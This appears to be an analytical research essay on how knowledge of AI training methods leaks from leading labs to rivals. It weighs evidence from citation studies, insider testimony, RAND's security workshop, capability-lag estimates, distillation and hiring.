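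Teplitskiy and colleagues avoided these difficulties by studying finished computer science papers that attendees could already read online. Their data came from Confer, an app that built each attendee a personal conference timetable from the papers they marked as liked. Attendees could see only one of two talks held at the same time, so the researchers could compare two people who liked the same paper when only one of them had also liked a paper presented at the same time. They studied 2,481 users and 83,726 likes from 25 conferences.

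The chance that an attendee later cited a paper was

baseline + τ / (number of clashes + 1)

where the baseline depends on the paper and the attendee, and τ is the effect of being completely free to see the talk. Over two years, the average baseline was 2.4 percent and τ was 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent range of about 0.9 to 2.1. An attendee with no clashes therefore had a 3.9 percent chance of citing the paper, compared with 3.15 percent for someone with one clash. These are small numbers, but the talk raised the chance by more than half.

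People also learned from talks they hadn't planned to hear. If a session included a paper that an attendee liked, being free to go raised the attendee's chance of citing the session's other papers from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. These accidental discoveries accounted for about 30 percent of the extra citations.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When the researchers excluded every case without a clash, in case people had edited their timetables to remove clashes, the effect on liked papers rose from 1.5 to 4.3 points. The researchers knew who could attend a talk but not who did, so the effect of attending is probably larger than 1.5 points. Most of the data came from two conferences on how people use computers, rather than on machine learning.

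Listeners gained most from work similar to their own. The effect was 2.7 points for the quarter of liked papers closest to an attendee's earlier research, but it wasn't statistically significant for the more distant half. Researchers at a rival lab working on the same problem are therefore the sort of listeners likely to benefit most.

Attendees could already read the papers presented in the talks, so the talks probably spread ideas mainly by drawing attention to those papers. Remarks by OpenAI staff could have drawn attention to the earlier research behind o1 in the same way. When a lab has published nothing, a talk could matter more because it is the only source, or less because the speaker leaves out the details.

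### What a post on social media adds

The best evidence on machine learning itself comes from a study of two X accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that share new papers with large audiences. They posted half of the papers within a day of release and 95 percent within a week. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same year and the same conference or journal. The two papers were also similar in topic, number of authors and the authors' citation records.

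Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations (95 percent range 23 to 25), compared with 14 (13 to 15) for their matches. Papers shared by Komatsuzaki had a median of 31 (27 to 34), compared with 12 (10.5 to 13.5) for their matches.

Even with the matching, the accounts may have picked better papers. To test this, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference reviewers' scores, which were available for 939 of 7,222 pairs. The shared papers didn't score significantly higher.

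The researchers also used the review scores to correct their estimate of a post's effect on citations. For example, if 60 percent of shared papers and 41 percent of the others are in the more-cited half, the gap is 19 percentage points. If 53 percent of shared papers and 50 percent of the others are in the better-reviewed half, quality might explain 3 of those points, leaving 16 attributable to the post. In the real data, the gap before correction was 19 points, with a 95 percent range of 15 to 24. The corrected estimates were smaller, but all stayed above zero.

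This only works if hidden differences between papers affect reviewers' scores as much as they affect citations. A striking demonstration or a famous lab's name might attract the account's owner and future readers more than it impresses a reviewer. The matching didn't account for the authors' employers.

A randomized trial removes this problem, because chance decides which papers get a post. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Cȏté and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that eleven life scientists ran using their own popular Twitter accounts. Each scientist chose a journal. In each of ten rounds, held at most once a month, a random number generator selected five of the journal's new papers, one to tweet about and four as controls. This gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

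At the five journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the first day and 2.6 times as often on the second. Three years later, the tweeted papers averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar, 12 percent more than the controls' 12.0. The difference was 7 percent on Web of Science, which counts citations from fewer sources, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

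If the random variation is roughly normal, the Google Scholar result is compatible with anything from about 11 percent fewer citations to 34 percent more, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed to tweet 330 papers to detect a 12 percent gain and 770 to detect a 7 percent gain. But the trial would have clearly shown an effect large enough to double a typical paper's citations.

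Other journals have run similar trials. Most of the results below come from the review by Branch and colleagues, and the last comes from *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*.

| Field | Articles | Promotion | Citations compared with unpromoted articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 13% more after two years, not significant |
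| Cardiology | 694 | Twitter, plus a day of free access | 12% more, significance disputed |
| Headache research | 48 | Press releases, graphics and several platforms | 11–19% more after two years, depending on the database |
| Life sciences | 550 | One tweet by a well-known scientist | 7–12% more after three years, not significant |
| Neurosurgery | 177 | One post by the journal | 25% fewer after two years, not significant |

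Most of these results are consistent with a benefit of around 10 percent, although two of the campaigns involved more than posts. A trial in chest surgery reported a much bigger gain, but an outside reanalysis found none, and the original researchers stand by their result. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a trial of 162 articles in which the promoted ones got more online attention but not significantly more citations after a year.

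### Why the comparison and the trials disagree

The median paper shared by AK had 71 percent more citations than the median matched paper, and for Komatsuzaki the difference was 158 percent. Their choice of papers alone could produce gaps of this size. Suppose posts have no effect on citations, and that 100 papers on similar topics include 20 exciting ones, which will get 40 citations each, and 80 ordinary ones, which will get 12 each. Someone with good taste shares 15 of the exciting papers and 5 of the ordinary ones. The shared papers will average 33 citations and the rest about 14. If that person had chosen 20 papers at random, both groups would average about 18.

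*Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* (Peoples, Midway and colleagues, 2016) found that, among 1,599 articles, those with more tweets tended to get more citations. But when Branch and colleagues randomly chose which papers to tweet about in ecology and neighbouring fields, they found no clear gain in citations. At least part of the correlation probably exists because people tweet about papers that others would have cited anyway.

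But the trials may also have tested a weaker kind of post. The eleven scientists had about 15,000 followers each on average, and a typical tweet led to only 18 clicks on the link to the paper. Accounts of that size also tend to have many followers outside science, who don't write papers and so can't add citations. AK and Komatsuzaki reach a much larger audience that is particularly interested in machine learning, a field where readers must choose among thousands of new papers and researchers look for work they can build on within weeks.

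The true effect for machine learning is therefore probably between the small gains in the trials and the large gaps in the matched comparison. Someone running an account like AK's could measure it by listing the papers they planned to share and then not posting a random fifth of them.

All these posts pointed to papers that anyone could read. When Oriol Vinyals posted that pretraining had improved Gemini 3, he gave no paper to download or method to cite. He had also led the work, so his post carried more authority than a stranger's recommendation. The trials are therefore of little help in estimating how much such a post changes a rival's plans.

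### How soon rivals find out

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly information about new technology leaked. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

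In some industries, engineers changed employers, kept up informal networks with people at other firms and exchanged information at professional meetings. In others, rivals learned more from suppliers and customers, read patent applications closely or took the product apart. Mansfield's figures combine all these channels, so they don't show how much faster information leaked because people talked.

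AI labs have sometimes caught up much sooner. DeepSeek and Moonshot released reasoning models comparable to o1 within 130 days of its preview, while rivals of the firms Mansfield surveyed often needed longer just to learn how a new product worked. The two delays aren't equivalent, though, because OpenAI announced on the first day that it had used reinforcement learning, and anyone could study the model's answers, so less had to leak. Mansfield's survey also predates the web. Its estimate of about a year shows that secrets leaked long before social media, but is a poor guide to how long a secret would last at an AI lab today.

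### From citations to weeks of lead

Citation counts accumulate too slowly to measure a lead of a few weeks. Teplitskiy and colleagues focused on citations within two years, while Branch and colleagues measured them after three years and de Leon and McQuillin after four. If a talk led everyone to use an idea six weeks earlier, those totals would hardly change, even though a leading lab would lose six weeks of its lead.

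A small effect on each listener can also be a large one for a company, because the company may need only one employee to notice a good idea. Suppose a follower sends 50 people to a conference, and hearing a talk raises each person's chance of picking up an idea by 1.5 percentage points. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them picks it up because of the talk is

1 − 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 53 percent

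This isn't an estimate for AI labs. People from one company tend to notice the same things, and an engineer who likes an idea still has to persuade colleagues to spend compute on it. Changing the plan for a large training run can cost millions of dollars, so it is a much bigger decision than citing a paper.

The studies give good reason to believe that casual contact spreads ideas between organizations, and that people benefit most when they already work on something similar. But citations and patents don't record when a trailing lab heard a hint or what it was already planning, so they can't show how many weeks of its lead a leading lab loses.

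## What insiders and security experts say about talk in San Francisco

Most testimony about private conversation comes from people who have worked at the leading labs, run them or studied their security. They give few examples, and several have their own reasons to warn about leaks.

### How people meet

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, where the AI industry is hard to avoid. *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a café that sells a coffee co-branded with the cloud company CoreWeave, and a former mattress showroom where fans watch humanoid robots fight.

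Much of AI workers' social life takes place in shared houses. Fortune (2023) reported in January that they were gathering in "hacker houses" in Hayes Valley, a neighbourhood that was becoming known as Cerebral Valley. Residents lived and worked in the same building and had to take part in person. Mission Local reported that dozens of groups hosted about 75 AI events across the city that September.

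The blog Noahpinion describes a fairly small subculture of youngish people around the AI industry, many of whom live in group houses in San Francisco and on the peninsula to the south. Emerson, Cai and Baker-White (2024), in *The techbro turf war over AI's most hardcore hacker house*, report that two rival communities attracted some of the biggest names in Silicon Valley. Both were called AGI House, after artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. An excerpt in Longreads (2026) describes a reporter's visit to a house with five residents. One, who had Mark Zuckerberg's old room, lived there with his younger brother, who was building an AI startup. A third resident, who worked on something related to investment, kindly told the reporter it was okay to work in the media and not be founding a startup.

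These accounts show that people from different organizations have plenty of chances to talk. But many of the people described are founders or investors, who may know little about how a leading lab trains its models. We also can't infer what two people discuss from the fact that they share a kitchen.

Friendships also connect lab staff with podcasters. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel introduced Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as "my friend Leopold". In Patel's published transcript, Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing cluster for GPT-4 cost about $500 million. He said people who put it at $100 million were mistakenly quoting the rental price. A listener couldn't tell whether the estimate came from public prices or from something he had learned at OpenAI.

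### "Any SF party"

Aschenbrenner made the best-known claim about talk in San Francisco in Situational Awareness, a June 2024 essay series. He wrote that a spy who wanted the labs' key secrets could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows".

Aschenbrenner argued that the leading labs now make nearly all the important advances in algorithms and have stopped publishing them. In his view, many of these advances are simple enough to explain in a short conversation. Thousands of employees have access to the most important ones, and the labs hardly vet anyone or restrict who knows what. He also argued that developers are running out of text for pretraining, so a follower that doesn't learn the next breakthrough will be stuck, however many chips it buys. He concluded that keeping these secrets could be worth as much to the American labs as having 10 to 100 times more compute.

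The size of that advantage depends on how fast algorithms improve. Aschenbrenner assumed they become about 3.2 times more efficient each year, close to the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. He also estimated that American restrictions on chip exports might triple the cost of compute for Chinese labs. About one year of leaked algorithmic progress would offset that increase.

At the same rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years and a hundredfold advantage takes four. To gain that much, a follower would have to miss everything the leading lab learned in those two to four years and then obtain all of it. One remark at a party provides far less. If it gives a follower six weeks of algorithmic progress, that equals about 14 percent more compute. The follower would need about 17 such remarks, with no overlap, to gain a factor of ten.

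This calculation could undervalue a breakthrough. If a follower can't make any progress without a particular idea, the average rate of improvement is a poor measure of that idea's worth. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to find such ideas soon.

He had worked at OpenAI and seen its security from the inside, but he doesn't describe a particular conversation, identify a secret that escaped at a party or name a follower that used one. He had a good reason to omit such details, since they could have spread a secret further, but readers have to take his word for it. His one concrete case, the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google, involves alleged theft rather than careless talk. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed, without giving evidence, that China was downloading all the American labs' research and code every night.

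Aschenbrenner had an interest in his claim being believed. OpenAI had dismissed him shortly before he wrote the essays, and worse leaks would strengthen his argument that only the government could help the labs protect themselves against the most capable spies.

He also thought that only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, although more need to know the basic idea. A party guest who meets a random employee is therefore much more likely to hear the basic idea than how to implement it.

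### The 24-month forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He expected the breakthroughs to come from areas such as reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model improves by practising against itself) and training data written by AI.

He was right that reinforcement learning was important, and Chinese labs were using it successfully well before his deadline. DeepSeek and Moonshot released their reasoning models in January 2025, about seven months after his essays. In August 2026, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* described Chinese models as catching up with their American rivals.

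But Chinese labs didn't need a leak to get this breakthrough, since OpenAI had officially named the method and DeepSeek already had its own training algorithm. The labs got the technique about as soon as he feared, but the public record doesn't show that they got it through loose talk or spying.

Aschenbrenner might reply that the small gap is itself evidence of leaks, because he expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, but published research, distillation and independent discovery could also keep the gap small. The forecast is also hard to disprove, since an unnoticed leak would look the same from outside as no leak.

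### A few lines of code

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar warning in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, he said foreign spies mainly wanted specific knowledge about algorithms, sometimes only a few lines of code. He named China and assumed that some of the spying had already succeeded.

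As the head of a leading lab, Amodei should know much more about security incidents than most researchers. His warning is also more credible because it is awkward for him to suggest that companies like his have lost secrets. But he was asking the American government for help, and Anthropic stands to benefit from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors. He assumed that spies had succeeded but, in Techzine's account, didn't describe a case.

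Amodei was talking about espionage, but a secret that short could also come up in conversation. For example, the formula DeepSeek used to compare its model's attempts at a problem fits on one line, and an engineer could explain it in a minute.

### What RAND asked the experts

Aschenbrenner and Amodei each gave a personal view. RAND collected opinions more systematically at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in their own time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also held eight individual interviews.

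The experts considered which methods of obtaining algorithmic insights would work for five classes of attacker. The weakest class is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The strongest has 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND had identified 38 of the 44 methods on the final list in a study of how to protect model weights, and added six that apply especially to insights.

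Elicitation is one of the six, and can happen at a conference, at a dinner, in a technical forum or in a group chat. Another new entry is the risk from former employees, who may not realize that some of what they know belongs to their old employer.

Participants consistently ranked human sources as the most serious type of threat. These include people who are bribed, blackmailed or seduced, as well as employees who say too much. Participants considered such threats highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. This seems plausible for drawing information out of employees in conversation, since anyone invited to a party can ask a researcher about work.

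However, the feasibility score doesn't show how often people use a method or how much they learn from it. The experts gave yes-or-no answers about whether a method could work, which RAND combined and converted to a scale of 1 to 5. If the scale rises evenly with the share of experts who say yes, a method that 15 out of 20 think could work scores 4. A method that all of them think could work scores 5, even if it yields almost nothing.

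It also isn't clear how elicitation compared with the other methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix contains no scores and instead covers compartmentalization, the practice of limiting each piece of information to the staff who need it.

Eight of the twenty experts specialized in security engineering or security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research. They were better placed to judge how people get secrets out of organizations in general than how much a training team could do with a rival's remark. People who prevent leaks for a living may also be quicker than others to see them as a serious threat.

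RAND's entry on former employees cites a criminal case, but its entry on elicitation gives no example from AI. The participants' example of the attention mechanism leaking at a party was hypothetical, since Google published that idea in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate the damage from losing any particular insight. Their findings are compatible with party talk shortening the leading labs' lead by a few days or by many months.

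### Leaking and boasting

AI researchers were better represented in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), an interview study conducted in August and September 2025. Its 25 participants included seven research scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies. All 25 were anonymous, so they could speak more freely than Amodei could on a stage.

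In interviews about AI that can do AI research, participants were asked whether companies would release such systems or keep them for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them internal. But participants also mentioned pressures that would spread the capabilities anyway, including insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about what models can do.

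News of a milestone shows other labs that it is possible, but only if the news is true. Some of the more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have reasons to exaggerate because they depend on investors. If employees also exaggerate at parties, a competing lab could waste months trying to match a result that nobody has achieved.

Three of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study doubted that labs could keep an advantage by staying quiet. They mentioned employees changing jobs, espionage, other teams making the same discovery, and the general difficulty of keeping secrets. That count may be low because the standard questions didn't ask about leaks. The sample also wasn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 86 percent didn't take part.

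The interviews, the workshop and Aschenbrenner's essays all support the claim that information gets out through people. These sources may not be fully independent, since Aschenbrenner's essays were widely read in the field before RAND held its workshop. But the researchers raised leaks and boasting without being asked directly about either, and they had less to gain from an alarming answer than a security specialist or a chief executive. It is reasonable to believe them when they say such talk happens.

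These sources are badly placed to judge how much this talk helps trailing labs. Someone at a leading lab may know what a colleague gave away, but not whether the listener already knew it, believed it or acted on it.

### Ideas and execution

Aschenbrenner and Amodei think that some ideas are extremely valuable, but people in Silicon Valley often say that ideas are worth little and execution is everything. If this is true of AI, a lot of loose talk would do leading labs little harm, because a rival who hears a good idea still has to execute it.

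Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also distinguished between ideas and execution when discussing what AI systems would find difficult. They often expected coming up with ideas to be harder than carrying them out. Two said the real difficulty was validation, since it's easy to produce many ideas but hard to tell which are good. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few have a large effect, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify those few.

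If labs have the same difficulty, both sides of the dispute are partly right. Ideas may be easy to come by, but a lab has to spend compute and staff time to find out which ones work. A researcher who says that a method worked or failed is passing on the result of that test. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted the comments from their workshop into categories, and the one for insights as ideas covered both how easily people can share them, for instance in a 30-minute call, and the importance of knowing what doesn't work.

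The argument that execution matters is strongest when progress comes from many small improvements, as Jeff Dean said it did with Gemini 3. But even a short formula takes a lot of other work to use, as it did with DeepSeek's R1.

The answer also depends on who is listening. A small startup that hears how to train a better model may have neither the chips nor the engineers to try it, so for that startup, execution is almost everything. Aschenbrenner and Amodei were worried about well-funded Chinese developers that already train large models. These developers have most of what they need to carry out an idea, and may lack only the confidence to choose which one to pursue.

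## How fast followers catch up, and which channels explain it

The Chinese developers that worry Aschenbrenner and Amodei catch up quickly. In 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese and other freely downloadable models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Informal disclosure could help explain this short lag, but so could published papers, copied outputs, hiring and independent discovery.

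The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, from January to May 2026. In October 2025, it had put the average gap at three months, or 7 points. In a separate comparison by country, it found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

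Other testers estimate similar or longer lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills, according to NDTV, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026.

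### How to compute a lag

The ECI has to compare models that took different tests. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, the index assumes that each model has a single underlying capability *C*, and that each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of such a model, the predicted score is

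1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. If the slope is 0.1, a model 8 points more capable scores 69 percent, so the current gap between open and closed models is noticeable but not enormous.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. The closed frontier therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November, which puts the lag at Kimi's release at 153 days, or five months. Counting from GPT-5's release instead would give 256 days, more than eight months.

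The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. With Kimi K2.6 still the best open model, the lag would have reached 191 days by 28 May, when Epoch's measurement period ended. Epoch averages the lag over every day in the period.

This strict comparison gives an average lag of six months. The headline figure of four months comes from a looser rule that allows for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 met that threshold against Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models from December, its lag on release would shrink to 74 days, counted from the release of the next leading models on 5 February.

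### One model, several lags

The choice of test matters even more than the rule. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with several American models. The developer placed it between two recent Claude models on coding. On the commercial Artificial Analysis index it matched GPT-5.4, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

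| Yardstick | American model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6–2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |

On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. Both scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish the two models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7.

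*How far behind are open models?* reports a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open models roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models optimize harder for public tests. Models with good scores may also see little practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it had matched o1's test scores.

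Unreleased models cause a different problem. All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, so they don't change if the leader suddenly jumps ahead. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. But Anthropic had already given selected partners a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. By extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

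Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Employees can therefore talk about a method for weeks before outsiders can test the model. A rival who hears them gets a head start that the published lag doesn't include. Followers also wait between finishing a model and releasing it, so the two delays partly cancel out, but nobody outside the labs knows by how much.

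### Why a short lag doesn't reveal its cause

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, and concludes that AI capabilities "spread like wildfire". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent. These are differences in scores and can't be converted into a lag in months without knowing how fast scores were rising. They also don't prove that anything spread, because the gap would shrink in the same way if Chinese developers had invented their own methods, or if the tests had become too easy to separate the best models.

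A steady lag could have little to do with knowledge. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch tentatively attributes the fairly stable lag to an overall compute gap that also hasn't changed much. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

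Epoch assumes that a follower needs about three months for a new training run, even if it knows exactly what to do. With a four-month lag, that leaves one month to learn the method, test it and prepare the data. A follower that waited for the leader's paper, or even its product, would struggle to meet that schedule. The lag is therefore easier to explain by things that can happen before a release, such as talk, hiring and independent discovery.

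This is weak evidence, though, because a follower can reach GPT-5's score without GPT-5's methods, for example by combining older published techniques with more compute. It can also improve an existing model through further post-training, which may take much less than three months.

### Papers

Papers are the only public channel that regularly gives full recipes. The reports on R1, Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeekMath-V2 describe rewards, training stages and failed experiments in more detail than any podcast guest has given. But all three come from Chinese labs that are themselves followers, so their papers can't describe an unpublished American method until somebody has worked it out.

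Papers therefore probably explain why followers stay close to one another better than they explain how the first follower catches the leader. They also help the leaders, since American labs can read DeepSeek's papers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models.

### Model outputs

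Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can replace part of the leader's recipe without revealing it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which show Chinese organizations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways.

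Reuters points out that distillation could undercut American restrictions on chip sales to China, because it lets Chinese developers draw on the capabilities of their American rivals. The size of this effect depends on how much compute distillation saves.

Epoch roughly estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, though probably not tenfold. If it cut compute needs threefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still effectively be behind by a factor of about 3.3.

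The amount of data needed is not a serious obstacle to distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be more than 100 billion tokens, or over 25 times what DeepSeek used.

Small distilled models perform much worse than the original model. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5 percent, while its distilled versions with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1 and 33.8 percent. Epoch also doubts that training on another model's outputs can replace large-scale reinforcement learning.

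If followers relied mainly on distillation (training on leading models' outputs), they should be weakest in areas where those models often refuse to answer, such as hacking. Kimi K3 fits this prediction. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit, because CAISI found that it lagged less in cyber skills than overall. Distillation clearly helps followers, but the evidence is too inconsistent to measure how much of their catching up it explains.

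### Hiring

A new employee can bring all four levels of content, including the tacit knowledge that the laser builders could not get from articles. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) uses more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers moving among over 16,000 American companies. It then tests whether a company produced more, given its own capital and labour, when it hired AI workers from firms that had invested heavily in AI.

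Hiring AI workers from other companies raised productivity two to three times as much as hiring traditional IT workers. The gain was large when the workers came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments, but small otherwise. Leading AI labs probably resemble those companies, but most companies in the data were ordinary users of AI, and productivity is a very indirect measure of whether a new hire brought along a training method.

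Job moves by AI workers could also spread knowledge among the top companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, found that the top tenth of hiring companies took 73 percent of AI recruits in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010. But in the United States, only 73 percent of the companies at the centre of these moves kept a central position from one year to the next, compared with 91 percent in the network of other workers.

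Companies that became more central were later worth slightly more, but this could reflect investors' enthusiasm rather than knowledge. Li and colleagues also counted only moves between companies headquartered in the same region, so their figures don't cover an engineer who leaves OpenAI for a Chinese lab.

Such moves probably help Chinese labs less than moves within San Francisco help American ones. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices, and Epoch notes that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Hiring therefore explains short lags between neighbouring labs well, but the lag between the two countries less well.

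### Independent discovery

Competing labs read the same papers, run similar chips and see scores level off on the same tests, so they often have the same idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results at the 2025 mathematical olympiad within days of each other, too soon for either to have copied what the other announced. DeepSeek had its reinforcement-learning algorithm seven months before o1-preview came out.

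Independent discovery is hard to distinguish from informal disclosure. When two labs reach the same result in the same week, their staff may have been discussing it for months or may never have met. Epoch expects labs with more compute to find more new methods, because testing an idea at scale is expensive. If that's right, followers make enough discoveries of their own to stay close, but seldom enough to take the lead.

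### Talk

The best evidence of what followers can do with only an outline of a method comes from biology software. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won the CASP14 contest in late 2020. DeepMind presented the general design at the contest's conference but didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published its own program, RoseTTAFold.

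According to Epoch, the academics knew the broad design but not the exact architecture, the training objective or the training innovations. Their program scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy for the contest's proteins, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. They used perhaps half as much compute, which may account for some of the difference. Knowing only the broad design, they reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in about seven months, although they were specialists in the subject.

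A lab near the frontier may need far less time. Epoch's essay reports a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic didn't release one until February 2025, 165 days after o1-preview. If the claim is true, release dates greatly overstate how long a strong rival needs once it knows the direction. But the claim is hearsay, and Anthropic may already have been working on the same idea.

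### As labs publish less

The leading labs now publish less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish, including through a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Followers who lag by four to six months will have matched such a paper's result without it by about the time it appears.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers rate developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and companies added to the index. The index also covers matters such as a product's effects on its users, so it is only a rough guide to whether labs publish their methods.

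If followers depended on the leaders' papers, their lags should have grown, but there is little evidence that they did. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but the range for its latest score gap, 7 to 11 points, includes the earlier figure of 7. *How far behind are open models?* also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. But the UK institute's estimate for cyber skills was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. Doubleword's *Prediction* found an almost flat average of just under five months over 18 measures, while the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two.

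The leaders' papers may still have been important. Distillation may have made up for the decline in publishing, which began before most of these measurements. OpenAI had already withheld the design of GPT-4 in March 2023. By Epoch's reckoning, it took 14 months for a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4, whereas R1 took 130 days to match o1, for which OpenAI had named the training method. This suggests that knowing the general approach helps, but Chinese labs had also become much stronger in between.

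### Does silence make hints more valuable?

If researchers stop publishing their methods, hints may become more valuable because followers have nothing better, or they may become useless without a published recipe to complete them. Either could happen, depending on who stops publishing.

The follower described earlier, with ten possible directions, needs 33 weeks to find the right one alone and 9 with a correct hint. It might then need 40 weeks to build the model without a published recipe, but only 10 with one. These numbers are invented to show the logic.

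| What is public | Average time without a hint | With a correct hint | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading lab's full method | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | None |
| Recipes for all ten directions, but not which one the leader used | 43 weeks | 19 weeks | 24 weeks |
| No recipes | 73 weeks | 49 weeks | 24 weeks |

When a leading lab stops publishing, its followers move from the first row to the second, and the hint becomes valuable. If other labs and universities also stop publishing, followers move to the third row, where the hint still saves 24 weeks but the follower takes almost a year to finish. If the leader replaces its models every six months, the result may come too late to matter.

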